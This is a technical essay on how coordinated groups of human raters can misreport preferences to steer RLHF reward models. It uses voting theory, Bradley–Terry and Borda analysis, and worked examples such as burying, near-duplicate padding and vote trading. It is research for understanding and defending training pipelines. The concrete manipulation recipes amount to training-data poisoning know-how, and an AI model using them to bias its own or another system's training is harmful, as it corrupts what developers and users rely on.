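# Coordinated misreporting by groups of raters when their feedback trains a reward model

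## How raters' comparisons become a reward model, and what it means for a group to manipulate it

Once a language model has learned to predict text, its developer can train it further with a procedure usually called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The developer asks people, known as raters, to compare pairs of the model's responses, and fits a second model, the reward model, to predict those comparisons. The developer then trains the language model to give responses that the reward model scores highly. Each rater therefore has a small influence over a system that many other people will use, and raters who share an aim can pool their influence. They may agree to report preferences they do not hold if doing so brings the finished system closer to what they want.

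Voting theorists have studied agreements of this kind since the 1970s and know a good deal about which voting rules a group can exploit. But their theorems concern ballots and winners, and a reward model has neither in the ordinary sense.

### From one comparison to a trained policy

A rater sees a prompt, such as a question about whether to rent or buy a home, and two responses, and marks one as better. That mark is a pairwise comparison. Developers sometimes ask for a ranking of several responses instead, but they often split the ranking into pairs before training, as *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out.

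Raters partly decide what "better" means. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), Bai and colleagues at Anthropic in 2022 let their crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" as they saw fit and did not filter them by agreement with one another, whereas Ouyang and colleagues in the same year did filter. Under open instructions like Anthropic's, no comparison has a correct answer to check against, so a false preference looks exactly like a sincere but unusual one.

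To turn labels into scores, developers normally adopt the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $r(x,y)$ and assumes that the log-odds of preferring one response to another equal the difference of their scores:

$$P(y \succ y' \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,y')\big), \qquad \sigma(t)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

Equal scores mean a 50% chance either way, a gap of 1 means about 73%, and a gap of 2 about 88%. Fitting the model means choosing parameters $\theta$ that make the observed labels as likely as possible, or equivalently minimising

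$$\mathcal{L}(\theta)=\sum_{(x,\,y^+,\,y^-)} \log\Big(1+e^{-\left(r_\theta(x,y^+)-r_\theta(x,y^-)\right)}\Big),$$

where $y^+$ is the response the rater preferred and $y^-$ the one the rater rejected. The derivative of this loss shows how hard each label pulls. If the current scores give the preferred response a probability $p$ of winning, the label pulls the gap wider with force $1-p$. At a gap of 2, then, a label that agrees with the scores pulls with force 0.12 and one that contradicts them with force 0.88. Dissenting labels get most of the leverage, whether or not they are sincere.

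The fitted function $r_\theta$ is the reward model. It has to score responses that no rater saw, so developers don't store a separate score for each response. In the simplest design that Halpern and colleagues describe, they remove the last layer of a pretrained language model so that it outputs a list of features $\phi(y)$. They then use all the comparisons in the dataset to learn a single set of weights, one for each feature, which gives $r_\theta(y)=\langle\theta,\phi(y)\rangle$.

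The loss above contains no symbol for the rater because pooled training fits one reward model to all comparisons, regardless of who made them. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) calls this anonymous RLHF. The fit treats two raters who disagree as two noisy readings of one underlying opinion. Collecting more labels averages out disagreement that really is noise, but not the effect of labels that a group has agreed on in advance.

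The developer also cannot detect such a group by comparing the fitted scores with the raters' true average, because the pooled labels do not determine that average. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025) proved this in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* for the smallest case, two raters and two responses. With any algorithm, and even with perfectly representative data, there are raters whose average reward function is arbitrarily far from the fitted one.

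The last step trains the policy, meaning the language model itself, to score well under the reward model. The classical objective rewards high scores and charges a penalty for drifting away from the starting model $\pi_{\text{base}}$:

$$\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,r(x,y)-\tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big].$$

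KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. A larger $\beta$ weakens the penalty for drifting from $\pi_{\text{base}}$. If training reaches the exact optimum, the policy gives each response a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}$.

A small example shows how much this exponential matters. Suppose 100 raters label a single pair, 52 prefer response A and 48 prefer B, and the two scores can take any value. The best fit scores A above B by $\ln(52/48)$, about 0.08. If the starting model was equally likely to give either response, a policy trained with $\beta=10$ gives A 69% of the time. If five of A's supporters switch their labels, for whatever reason, the gap becomes $\ln(47/53)$, about −0.12, and the policy gives A 23% of the time.

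### Voters, options and a rule

In voting theory, an election consists of voters, a list of options, and a rule that picks a winner from the voters' rankings. Procaccia and colleagues apply this to RLHF by treating raters as voters and the training algorithm as the rule. It is less clear what counts as an option, and they mention three possibilities: a response, a prompt together with its response, or the language model that generated the response.

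Most voting rules sometimes give someone a reason to lie. Suppose 100 voters each name one option, and the option named most often wins. Forty-five rank A first, 35 rank B first, and the other 20 rank C first, B second and A last. If everyone is honest, A wins. If 11 of the 20 C voters name B instead, B wins by 46 votes to 45, and all 11 prefer that result. None of them could have changed the winner alone, because A led B by ten votes.

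Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 independently showed that a voter can sometimes gain by misreporting under any voting rule that meets three conditions, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter's favourite always wins. The rule must choose exactly one winner, without using chance, from three or more options; voters may hold any strict ranking of those options; and every option must win under some set of ballots.

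Dropping any condition of the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem allows voting rules that give nobody a reason to lie, though some of these rules are not worth using. Shah notes in the lecture slides *CSC304 L15* that one such rule ignores the ballots and always elects the same option. The theorem excludes it by requiring that every option can win. Some versions, such as the one in *A Missing Proof of The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* (2018), instead require unanimity, meaning that an option every voter ranks first must win. With only two options, majority voting gives nobody a reason to lie. Median rules also work if the voters' rankings follow a known pattern, for instance when the options lie along a line and each voter prefers those closer to a favourite point.

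Adding a lottery to a voting rule does less to prevent lying than one might hope. Gibbard extended the theorem to rules that use a lottery in 1977, and *Voting with Coarse Beliefs* (2014) gives the result. Any lottery rule that leaves voters no reason to lie is a random mixture of rules that each depend on a single voter's ballot and rules under which only two options can ever win. If the rule must also never pick an option when another would suit some voters better and none worse, it has to be a random dictatorship, which draws a voter by lot and follows that voter's choice.

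The theorem applies to reward models, at least in the worst case. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) uses a mapping between RLHF problems and elections to show that an algorithm that gives none of its $k$ raters a reason to lie can, on some problems, achieve at most $1/k$ of the best possible average welfare. Such worst cases require raters whose preferences vary freely. Wojtowicz and colleagues observe that when every rater's utility is a weighted sum of fixed features, fewer preferences are possible than the classical theorems require, and more rules are safe from manipulation.

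### Strategyproof and group-strategyproof

Here $f$ is the rule, $R_i$ is rater $i$'s honest report, $R_i'$ is a false report from rater $i$, and $R_{-i}$ contains everyone else's reports. The symbol $\succsim_i$ means "at least as good in $i$'s view", and $\succ_i$ means "strictly better in $i$'s view".

A rule $f$ is **strategyproof** if $f(R_i,R_{-i})\succsim_i f(R_i',R_{-i})$ for every rater $i$, honest report $R_i$, false report $R_i'$ and combination of reports $R_{-i}$ from the other raters. This is demanding because honesty must be a best reply even when the others lie.

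For groups, a coalition $S$ replaces the single rater. A coalition is any set of genuine raters who agree on what each will report, and $R_S'$ denotes their joint false reports. Two definitions of group manipulation are in use.

- In the **strong form**, a rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition has a joint misreport with $f(R_S',R_{-S})\succsim_i f(R_S,R_{-S})$ for every member and $\succ_i$ for at least one. No group can help one of its members without hurting another.
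- In the **weak form**, a rule is group-strategyproof if no coalition has a joint misreport with $f(R_S',R_{-S})\succ_i f(R_S,R_{-S})$ for every member. No group can make all its members better off.

The strong and weak forms differ in how they treat coalitions where some members gain nothing by lying. If one rater benefits from a joint lie and an indifferent colleague joins in as a favour, a rule that allows this violates the strong form but not the weak one. Any rule that meets the strong form also meets the weak one, and any rule that meets the weak one is strategyproof, since a single rater is a coalition of one.

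A strategyproof procedure need not be group-strategyproof. If two people each decide the other's outcome and have no say over their own, neither can gain by lying alone, so the arrangement is strategyproof. But both can gain if they agree to lie in each other's favour. Chen, Podimata and colleagues (2018), in *Strategyproof Linear Regression in High Dimensions*, identified a wide family of procedures that fit a line or plane to people's reported data and are strategyproof but not group-strategyproof.

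The literature uses one name for both forms. Chen and colleagues use "group strategyproof" for the strong form. *Strategy-proof interval aggregation* (Yu, 2026), which studies how a group should choose an interval such as the start and end of an event, uses the same name for the weak form. *Single-Peaked Domain Augmented with Complete Indifference* (2026) avoids the ambiguity by writing "weakly group strategy-proof". *Equivalence between individual and group strategy-proofness under stability* (2023) argues for the weak form as a description of behaviour because, when every member gains, each clearly has a reason to join. That seems too narrow for raters who know one another or share a cause, since they may misreport to help others even when they gain nothing themselves.

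Anyone using a theorem from this literature has to check whether it uses the strong or the weak form. The strong form excludes more coalitions, so a proof that a rule is safe establishes more if it uses that form. A proof that hardly any rule is safe establishes more in the weak form, because it shows that most rules fail even the easier test.

RLHF also requires a definition of an honest report. Kleine Buening and colleagues give each rater a fixed set of comparisons and a true reward function. A truthful rater draws labels at random from the Bradley–Terry probabilities implied by that function, while a strategic rater uses some other reward function. The paper judges the result by the rater's expected reward from the final policy, on the grounds that people care about how the system behaves, not about intermediate scores. In Wojtowicz and colleagues' model, each person reports a complete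 vector of preferences instead of labels, and the result is judged by that person's expected welfare from the deployed model. Replacing the single rater with a coalition gives the group definitions in either setting.

A coalition in this sense differs from three similar threats, which call for different defences. A lone strategic rater misreports for the same reasons but controls only one person's labels. A saboteur wants the system to fail and will accept any outcome that damages it, so a defence that makes honesty more rewarding than misreporting won't deter them. A person with many accounts submits several raters' worth of labels to promote one set of preferences, so the problem becomes checking identities.

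### Why a single comparison is safe

With two options and a majority vote, no group gains by lying. Suppose A wins when everyone is honest. Only people who prefer B would gain from a change, and they have already voted for B. To overturn the result, a coalition would need at least one member who prefers A to vote for B, and the change would hurt that member. Majority voting therefore meets even the strong form of group-strategyproofness.

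*Lecture Notes on Voting Theory* (2021) proves that, for two options and an odd number of voters, majority rule is the only strategyproof rule that treats all voters alike and both options alike.

Indifferent voters weaken the result a little. If A leads by a single vote, and one of the people who voted for A has no preference, that person can switch to B to please a friend without being worse off. The strong form then fails, but the weak form still holds because the voter who switched gained nothing.

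The same argument works for a reward model trained on one pair. Each additional label for A increases the fitted gap, which makes the policy more likely to give A. A rater who prefers A wants that probability as high as possible, and an honest label already raises it as much as one label can. In the earlier example, the five raters who switched their labels from A to B cut A's share from 69% to 23%, which hurt only themselves and those who agreed with them.

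That argument makes two assumptions, however. The first is that each rater wants the model to give the preferred response as often as possible. A rater who would like the model to give both answers about equally often might have reason to label against their own mild preference. The second is that an honest rater always marks the response they prefer. Under the definition of Kleine Buening and colleagues, a truthful rater whose own scores for the two responses differ by 1 marks the preferred one only 73% of the time. The rater could gain by marking it every time, which that definition counts as lying, so even a single comparison can be manipulated. Most people would hardly call this misreporting, though, and for a coalition it is more natural to call a label false when it favors the response the rater likes less. Under that standard, a single comparison is safe from manipulation if raters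 want as much as possible of what they prefer.

Manipulation therefore requires either three or more responses, as when the C voters gave up a favourite that could not win, or several linked comparisons. If comparisons are linked, a rater can give a false label where little is at stake and benefit elsewhere. The link may be a bargain between raters who care about different questions, or the reward model's shared weights. Kleine Buening and colleagues construct an example with shared weights and a single strategic rater, who strongly disagrees with all the others. This rater overstates a preference about a feature that matters to nobody and thereby gains a large influence over the policy on the features that do matter.

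### Where voting results and reward models part ways

*Mapping Social Choice Theory to RLHF* (Dai and Fleisig, 2024) contrasts the finite list of options that voting theorems assume with the infinite space of possible responses, from which raters see only samples. The raters' labels are used to fit the reward model's parameters, perhaps billions of them, which determine the scores of all responses to all prompts. Halpern and colleagues describe a theorem of Ge and colleagues on reward models that are linear in fixed features. In some cases every rater prefers one response to another and the fitted model still scores them the other way round, because comparisons elsewhere in the data dominate the shared weights. Respecting a unanimous preference is about the least one can ask of a voting rule, so if even that can fail, any other guarantee needs a new proof before it can be applied to reward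 models. Because the weights are shared, a coalition's false labels can affect prompts its members never saw, but the members will also find the effect harder to predict.

Voters in the theorems also submit a full ranking of the options, while raters label only some pairs, with noise. Dai and Fleisig stress that nothing guarantees which raters will judge which responses. In the model that Procaccia and colleagues use, each query goes to one rater drawn at random. A coalition that makes up 5% of the pool then supplies about 5% of the labels overall, but it supplies the only label on any query that reaches a member. Some raters also influence what the pool compares, whereas voters in the theorems cannot add candidates to the ballot. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists both the labels and the choice of comparisons among the ways contributors who understand the aggregation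 rule can shape the outcome, and Procaccia and colleagues note that crowdworkers at Anthropic have written the prompts themselves.

Finally, a policy produces probabilities rather than a single winner. A coalition that falls one vote short in an election doesn't change the result, but every false label moves a policy's probabilities, by an amount that depends on $\beta$. In the example with 100 raters, when $\beta=1$ the policy reproduces the split among the raters, so five switched labels lower A's share from 52% to 47%. At $\beta=10$, the same five labels lower it from 69% to 23%. As $\beta$ grows without limit, A's share approaches 100% without the switch and 0% with it, as in a majority vote.

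## Finding the voting rule inside a trained reward model

Theorems about manipulation apply to particular voting rules. A coalition that can exploit one rule may be powerless under another, so the first task is to find out which rule a training procedure follows. Developers who fit a reward model don't choose a voting rule, but their loss function acts as one by determining which response gets the highest score for any set of labels. The standard Bradley–Terry fit gives the highest score to the Borda count winner, under conditions that real training only partly meets.

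### Why a Bradley–Terry fit counts wins

Take one prompt and a finite list of responses, and give each response its own free score. Suppose $N$ raters each compare every pair, and let $W(y,y')$ be the number who prefer $y$ to $y'$. At the minimum of the Bradley–Terry loss, its derivative with respect to every score is zero. For response $y$ this means

$$\sum_{y'\neq y} N\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\;=\;\sum_{y'\neq y} W(y,y').$$

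The left-hand side is the number of comparisons that $y$ should win according to the fitted scores, and the right-hand side is the number it won. At the optimum, the two are equal for every response.

Scores and wins therefore rank the responses in the same order. If $y$ has a higher score than $z$, it has a higher fitted chance than $z$ of beating any third response, and a better than even chance of beating $z$. So $y$ has more fitted wins, and therefore more observed wins. If the scores are equal, so are the wins. A response's total wins are its Borda count, which textbooks usually describe as points. With three options, each voter gives two points to their first choice, one to their second and none to their last.

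Halpern and colleagues trace the equation to a 1929 paper by Ernst Zermelo on tournament results, and the statement about Borda rankings to Anderson and colleagues in 2009. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, connected the Borda result to disagreement among raters. They use "hidden context" for anything that influences a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the rater's identity. They proved that pooled training aggregates these hidden differences by Borda count if the data are unlimited, pairs are drawn uniformly at random and scores can take any value. From this they concluded that raters can sometimes gain by misreporting, since voters can do so under the Borda count.

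Procaccia and colleagues add a small penalty on large scores to the fit, because otherwise the loss may have no minimum. If a response never wins, for example, lowering its score always improves the fit. They showed that, with a penalty of strength $\lambda$, a response's observed win rate equals its fitted win rate plus $\lambda$ times its score. That sum still rises with the score, so the scores still give the Borda ranking.

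The Borda count reflects how often raters prefer a response, but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a chatbot that advises students on college admissions and learns from its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. A few need the information badly, but their labels count no more than anyone else's, so the chatbot learns to leave it out. Because honest labels can't show how much these students care, they can gain more influence only by misreporting, for instance by ranking a strong rival to their preferred response below responses they like even less.

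### Five raters out of a hundred

Suppose 100 raters compare three responses, A, B and C, to one prompt. 52 raters prefer A to B and B to C, and the other 48 prefer B to A and A to C. If everyone is honest, A wins 152 comparisons, 52 against B and 100 against C. B wins 148, 48 against A and 100 against C.

Some of the 48 now agree to report B over C over A. They still rank their favourite first but put its only serious rival last, a tactic voting theorists call burying.

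| Raters who bury A | Wins for A | Wins for B | Wins for C | Highest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 152 | 148 | 0 | A |
| 1 | 151 | 148 | 1 | A |
| 4 | 148 | 148 | 4 | A and B tie |
| 5 | 147 | 148 | 5 | B |

Each false label takes one win from A and gives it to C. One leaves the order unchanged, four produce a tie, and five put B first. The comparison between A and B stays at 52 to 48, so an auditor who looks only at those two leading responses will find nothing wrong. The false labels are all in the comparison between A and C, where 95 of the 100 raters still prefer A.

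The scores change because the fit must match each response's total wins and cannot also match every pair's result. With five raters burying A, the fitted scores give B a 50.5% chance of beating A, although B won only 48% of its comparisons with A.

As in the single-pair example, each false label changes the policy even when the ranking stays the same. Suppose the starting model gives all three responses equally often, the fit has no penalty on large scores, and $\beta=10$. If everyone is honest, the policy gives A 69% of the time. One rater who buries A cuts that to 64%, and five cut it to 45%.

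Burying can also backfire when $\beta$ is small. At $\beta=1$, the five raise B's share from 48% to almost 50%, but they also raise C's share from zero to about 1.3%. A member whose preference for A over C is more than about 1.5 times as strong as their preference for B over A would have done better to be honest. At $\beta=10$, C's share is negligible and burying does its users almost no harm.

### A method that still selects A

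A still beats B by 52 to 48 and C by 95 to 5 when five raters bury it, so it remains the Condorcet winner. The Borda count can fail to elect a Condorcet winner, and *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* lists this among the weaknesses that RLHF inherits from Borda.

Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) avoids this failure, at least in its idealised form. It uses the comparisons to set up a game instead of giving each response a score. Two policies answer the same prompt, and each receives as its payoff the probability that a randomly chosen rater prefers its answer. Training looks for a policy $\pi$ that does as well as possible against its worst opponent:

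$$\max_{\pi}\min_{\pi'}\;P(\pi\succ\pi').$$

In the example, a policy that always gives A is preferred 52% of the time against one that always gives B, and 95% of the time against one that always gives C. Any policy that sometimes gives B or C loses to it, so always giving A is the only equilibrium. *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that whenever a Condorcet winner exists, the game has a unique equilibrium, which selects that winner. No coalition of B's supporters can change the outcome here, because even if all 48 buried A, A would still beat both B and C by 52 to 48.

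Voting theorists call the solution of this game a maximal lottery. Majority preferences can form a cycle, in which one response beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. No response is then a Condorcet winner, so the solution is a lottery that spreads probability over the responses in the cycle. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) reports an experiment with cyclic preferences over three colours, in which a language model trained this way came to name each colour about a third of the time.

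In practice, developers also penalise drift from the starting model in Nash learning, which brings back some of the Borda count. At the equilibrium of the penalised game, the policy multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its win rate against the policy's own mix of responses. After the five have buried A, A's win rate is two points higher than B's when the opposing response is A or B, and five points lower when it is C. If A and B started out equally likely, B overtakes A when more than two-sevenths of the policy's responses are C. Since nearly all the raters put C last, that requires either a starting model that gives C very often or a penalty so strong that training barely changes the policy.

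In *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025) prove that neither the Borda count nor the maximal lottery keeps a group's influence within a limit set by its share of the raters. They also show that no method can compute a random dictatorship from pooled comparisons alone, so training on pooled comparisons cannot, in general, implement one.

### How sampling and near-duplicates change the count

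The match with the ordinary Borda count requires that each pair be compared equally often. Suppose the developer instead draws both responses in each comparison independently from a pool where some responses are more common than others. Halpern and colleagues' version of the theorem still applies, but to a weighted count in which a response's Borda score is its chance of beating a response drawn from the same pool.

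This changes how large a coalition has to be. In the example, burying hurts A only in comparisons with C, so it works better when C comes up more often. With the raters' preferences unchanged, B's supporters need three raters if C makes up half the pool, five if it makes up a third, and 19 if it makes up a tenth.

The same weighted count appears in direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) prove in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* that the higher a response's weighted Borda score, the more DPO raises its probability relative to the starting model. In one of their examples, two equally common types of user disagree about two responses that appear equally often in the data. Raising the share of a third response from 2% to 4% changes which of the two the policy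 favours, even with unlimited comparisons.

Shirali and colleagues found the same sensitivity in a Pew Research Center survey that asked 5,101 people how likely they were to consider an electric vehicle for their next purchase. They estimated a reward for each answer within each political group and computed the Borda ranking from these rewards. Shifting a fifth of the sampling probability among the four answers changed which one came first. They simulated the comparisons from survey answers, so this is evidence about realistic disagreement rather than about a deployed reward model.

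Even the weighted version does not fit every dataset, because developers may compare some pairs often and others rarely, in a pattern that independent draws could not produce. For each response, fitted wins still equal observed wins, but the totals no longer determine the ranking, because the responses were compared with different alternatives. A response compared mostly with weak alternatives can have many wins and still deserve a modest score.

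Near-duplicate responses have an effect similar to oversampling. Language models often produce many versions of the same answer, which voting theorists would call clones. Suppose the list contains C and four close paraphrases of it, with every pair compared equally often. If every rater is honest, A has 552 wins and B has 548. A single rater who ranks all five versions of C above A takes five wins from A and puts B first. Without the paraphrases, A would still win an honest count, but it would take five raters to put B first.

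Procaccia and colleagues proved that the standard fit is not robust to such near-copies and proposed a weighted version that is. Their method weights each response by the share of the response space that lies closest to it, so a cluster of paraphrases must share its region's weight. They tested it on answers to a single prompt, using language models in place of human raters, and found that adding near-copies changed the standard fit much more than the weighted one. The protection depends on the chosen measure of distance, and the method does not determine whether C's region is larger than it should be.

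Nash learning does better here because A beats each paraphrase of C just as it beats the original. Exact copies never affect a maximal lottery, as Halpern and colleagues note, but near-copies can, however slightly they differ.

### When scores share features

The most serious departure from the Borda count comes from the reward model's shared weights, because the proof has to move one score at a time. For a model that is linear in fixed features $\phi(y)$, setting the derivatives to zero gives only

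$$\sum_y \phi(y)\,\big[\text{fitted wins}(y)-\text{observed wins}(y)\big]=0.$$

Fitted and observed wins now have to agree only after each response's wins are multiplied by its features and summed over all responses, so the fitted wins for an individual response can be far from the observed wins.

In an extreme case, the reward model uses a single feature, such as how detailed a response is. Suppose this feature is 1 for B, 0.5 for A and 0 for C. All 100 raters honestly prefer both A and B to C, so the fitted weight on detail is positive and B must score above A. The best fit predicts about 174 wins for B, 100 for A and 26 for C, while the observed totals are 148, 152 and 0. At $\beta=1$, a policy that started with equal probabilities produces B about four times as often as A, even though A has more wins and every rater was honest.

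If A is the most detailed response and B has the middle value, the restriction helps A instead. Even if all 48 of B's supporters lie, they cannot give B the highest score. They would have to reverse the weight on detail, but the other 52 raters outnumber them on every pair. Shared features can therefore produce the result a coalition wants or make it impossible, and the figure of five raters applies in neither case.

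Adding features does not solve the problem in general. The theorem about reversed unanimous preferences in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) covers a wide family of convex losses, including Bradley–Terry's. The Borda count always respects unanimity, so a fit that reverses a unanimous preference cannot be a Borda count. The same fits can also fail to return the majority's ranking when the majority preferences form a consistent ranking that the model can represent, though the Borda count can fail this requirement too. Their counterexample has two groups of raters with almost opposite rankings, complete data and equally many comparisons for every pair, so balanced sampling alone is not enough to make the fit match the Borda count.

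In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) explain the failure using an example with just one rater, three responses and a limit on the total size of the weights. In two of the comparisons, the responses differ greatly, almost entirely in the first feature. In the third, the difference is tiny, and the preferred response is slightly worse on the first feature but better on the second. The best-fitting model puts nearly all the weight on the first feature, so it gets the third comparison wrong. With several raters, no explicit limit is needed because large score gaps already increase the loss when raters disagree.

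They also show that unanimity can fail when the reward is a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a small neural network with one hidden layer and bounded parameters. These are worst cases, and neither result shows how often a large reward model departs from the Borda count. A linear fit does respect unanimity on idealised data, where the differences between compared responses have equal length and are spread evenly over all directions, but it can still fail to reproduce the majority's ranking.

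There is little evidence that fitted models follow the Borda count. Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a reward function to synthetic comparisons of options on a line, and the learned scores agreed closely with the Borda count. But a language-model reward must score far more varied responses, many of which appear in very few comparisons. Developers can run a partial check on prompts with enough data by comparing each response's observed and fitted win rates, after allowing for any penalty on large scores. Large gaps mean that the order is determined by the shared parameters rather than the count of wins.

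### Which method resembles which rule

Two alternatives make the rule easier to identify. Some developers take a majority vote on each pair before training and keep only the winner. Halpern and colleagues note that a Bradley–Terry fit to these labels follows the Copeland rule, which ranks options by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. In the example, A wins two contests and B wins one, whether or not five raters bury A. Ge and colleagues show that, with linear rewards, majority labels restore the majority's ranking but not unanimity. They propose a different procedure based on Copeland scores that satisfies both requirements. *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* (2026) presents a later algorithm that also learns a linear reward and violates the two requirements less often than the linear Bradley–Terry fit.

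The other alternative is to hold an actual vote. Freedman (2026, *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment*) fits a small reward model for each rater. When a user asks a question, a jury of these models ranks the candidate responses, and a voting rule chosen by the developer picks the answer. Freedman uses instant-runoff voting in the main experiments and compares it with alternatives that include Borda and Copeland.

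| Training method | Voting rule it resembles | Conditions for the match |
|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry reward model, pooled labels | Borda count | A free score for each response; equally many comparisons per pair; ample data |
| The same, with some responses sampled more often | Borda count weighted by sampling frequency | A free score for each response; both responses drawn independently from one pool; ample data |
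| DPO | The same weighted Borda count, applied to changes from the starting model | An unrestricted policy; independent draws; ample data |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, majority labels | Copeland rule | A free score for each response; a reliable majority on every pair |
| Bradley–Terry reward model, linear in fixed features | No standard rule in general | The fit can reverse even a unanimous preference |
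| Nash learning from human feedback | Maximal lottery, which selects the Condorcet winner if there is one | An unrestricted policy; accurate preferences for every pair; no penalty for drift |
| A reward model for each rater, then a vote | Whichever rule the developer chooses | Each model ranks the candidates as its rater would |

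## Trading votes across comparisons

The coalitions described so far worked on the responses to a single prompt. But raters label many prompts and care about some more than others, so two raters with different concerns can trade labels. One might label medical answers against a mild preference of their own if the other does the same with political answers. Political scientists call this vote trading, or logrolling. *Revealing the Anatomy of Vote Trading* (2016) describes the usual case, in which two legislators each vote for the other's favoured bill so that both bills pass. According to *It Is Easy For Multi-Issue Bundles To Advance Anti-Democratic Agendas* (2023), self-interested voters give away votes on issues that matter little to them in exchange for votes on issues that matter more.

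In August 2026 Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, under certain conditions, pooled training gives a lone rater no reason to lie. Two raters can still gain by trading votes under those conditions.

### Pooled training as a random draw of raters

In their model, the deployed system answers queries, each consisting of a prompt and two candidate responses. Let $\alpha_z$ be the difference between the two responses' features on query $z$, and let $\theta_n$ be rater $n$'s own weights on those features. Then $\alpha_z^\top\theta_n$ is how much more rater $n$ values the first response than the second. A system with weights $\theta$ picks the first response with probability $\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)$, and rater $n$'s welfare is the utility this gives them compared with a coin flip:

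$$U_n(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z^\top\theta_n\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big]=\theta_n^\top\psi(\theta),\qquad \psi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\alpha_z\big(\sigma(\alpha_z^\top\theta)-\tfrac12\big)\Big].$$

Wojtowicz and colleagues call the vector $\psi(\theta)$ the system's impact. It has one entry per feature and, together with a rater's weights, determines that rater's welfare.

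Now let $\mu_z$ be the share of labels on query $z$ that favour the first response. Setting the derivative of the Bradley–Terry loss to zero gives the condition from the previous section, that fitted and observed wins agree once both are weighted by features. If queries are equally common in training and in deployment, this condition fixes the impact of the fitted weights $\hat\theta$:

$$\psi(\hat\theta)=\mathbb{E}_z\big[\alpha_z(\mu_z-\tfrac12)\big].$$

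Each rater's expected welfare is the same under the fitted model as under a much simpler procedure that draws one label at random for each query and gives the response marked by the rater who gave that label. The two procedures may answer individual queries quite differently, because shared weights can prevent the model from matching every $\mu_z$. These errors cancel in the sum over queries because the raters' utilities are linear in the same features that the model uses.

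This result differs from that under the Borda count, which rewards burying, because the developer deploys a different kind of system. In the earlier example, the policy chose among all three responses and, at $\beta=10$, heavily favoured high scores. Here the system chooses between only two responses, with probabilities given by their Bradley–Terry scores. Suppose users met the pairs A–B, A–C and B–C equally often. If a supporter of B buried A below C, the total effect on that rater's welfare across the three pairs would be exactly the same as that of one extra vote for C over A, which the rater would not want because they prefer A to C.

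This is also consistent with the proof by Kim and colleagues that no method can compute a random dictatorship from pooled comparisons. A random dictatorship depends on how many raters rank each response first, which pairwise labels determine when each query has two responses but not when it has three or more.

### Why a lone rater gains nothing

If every rater always marks the response they prefer, pooled training has the same effect as a form of voting by issues, in which the votes on each question decide only that question. Let $s_{z,n}=1$ if rater $n$ votes for the first response on query $z$ and $-1$ if they vote for the second. A function $f_z$ turns the votes on query $z$ into a number between $-1$ (always give the second response) and $1$ (always give the first). It must follow a unanimous vote, and it must never fall when a rater switches to the first response. Majority rule and the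 average of the votes both meet these requirements, and pooled training matches the average.

Rater $n$'s welfare under any such rule is

$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_z\big[f_z(s_{z,1},\dots,s_{z,N})\;\alpha_z^\top\theta_n\big].$$

The expectation has one term per query, and the rater's vote on a query affects only that query's term. Whatever the others do, an honest vote maximises that term, so voting honestly on every query maximises the total. Voting by issues is therefore strategyproof.

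If each rater also supplies the same share of the labels on every query, averaging the votes gives the same expected welfare as a random dictatorship. Gibbard (1977), in *Manipulation of Schemes that Mix Voting with Chance*, showed that lottery rules safe from manipulation are built from two kinds of rule. The average vote resembles both, since it is a lottery over raters and a series of two-way votes.

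The guarantee for a lone rater weakens in two situations that developers should expect. One is noise, which always lets a rater gain by exaggerating, as it does with a single comparison. Take a rater with a third of the labels who values "yes" over "no" by 3 on one query and by −1 on another, equally common query. Honest noisy labels contribute about 0.265 to this rater's welfare. Labelling as if both preferences were twice as strong raises that to 0.312, and always marking the preferred response raises it to 0.333. If everyone always marks the preferred response, the labels become deterministic and the guarantee returns. Wojtowicz and colleagues also prove that the gap between the noisy and deterministic cases shrinks exponentially as raters become more decisive, though a single near-tie in a rater's preferences makes the bound weak.

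A mismatch between training and deployment does more damage because it can give raters a reason to submit a plainly false label. Suppose a rater mildly likes detail and strongly dislikes jargon. Some training pairs contrast a plain, brief response with a detailed one full of jargon, and the rater prefers the brief one. If users only face choices about detail, the rater does better by marking the jargon-filled response as the winner, since that label raises the learned weight on detail and the extra jargon never appears in deployment. Wojtowicz and colleagues acknowledge that developers may not know the deployment queries.

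### Two raters can gain where one cannot

Wojtowicz and colleagues define strategyproofness for one person at a time. The following example is a new calculation in their model, not one of their results, and it keeps every condition that protects a lone rater. Two equally common queries have separate features, and each is answered "yes" or "no". Three raters each supply a third of the labels. The numbers below show how much more each rater values "yes" than "no" on each query.

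- Rater 1: 3 and −1
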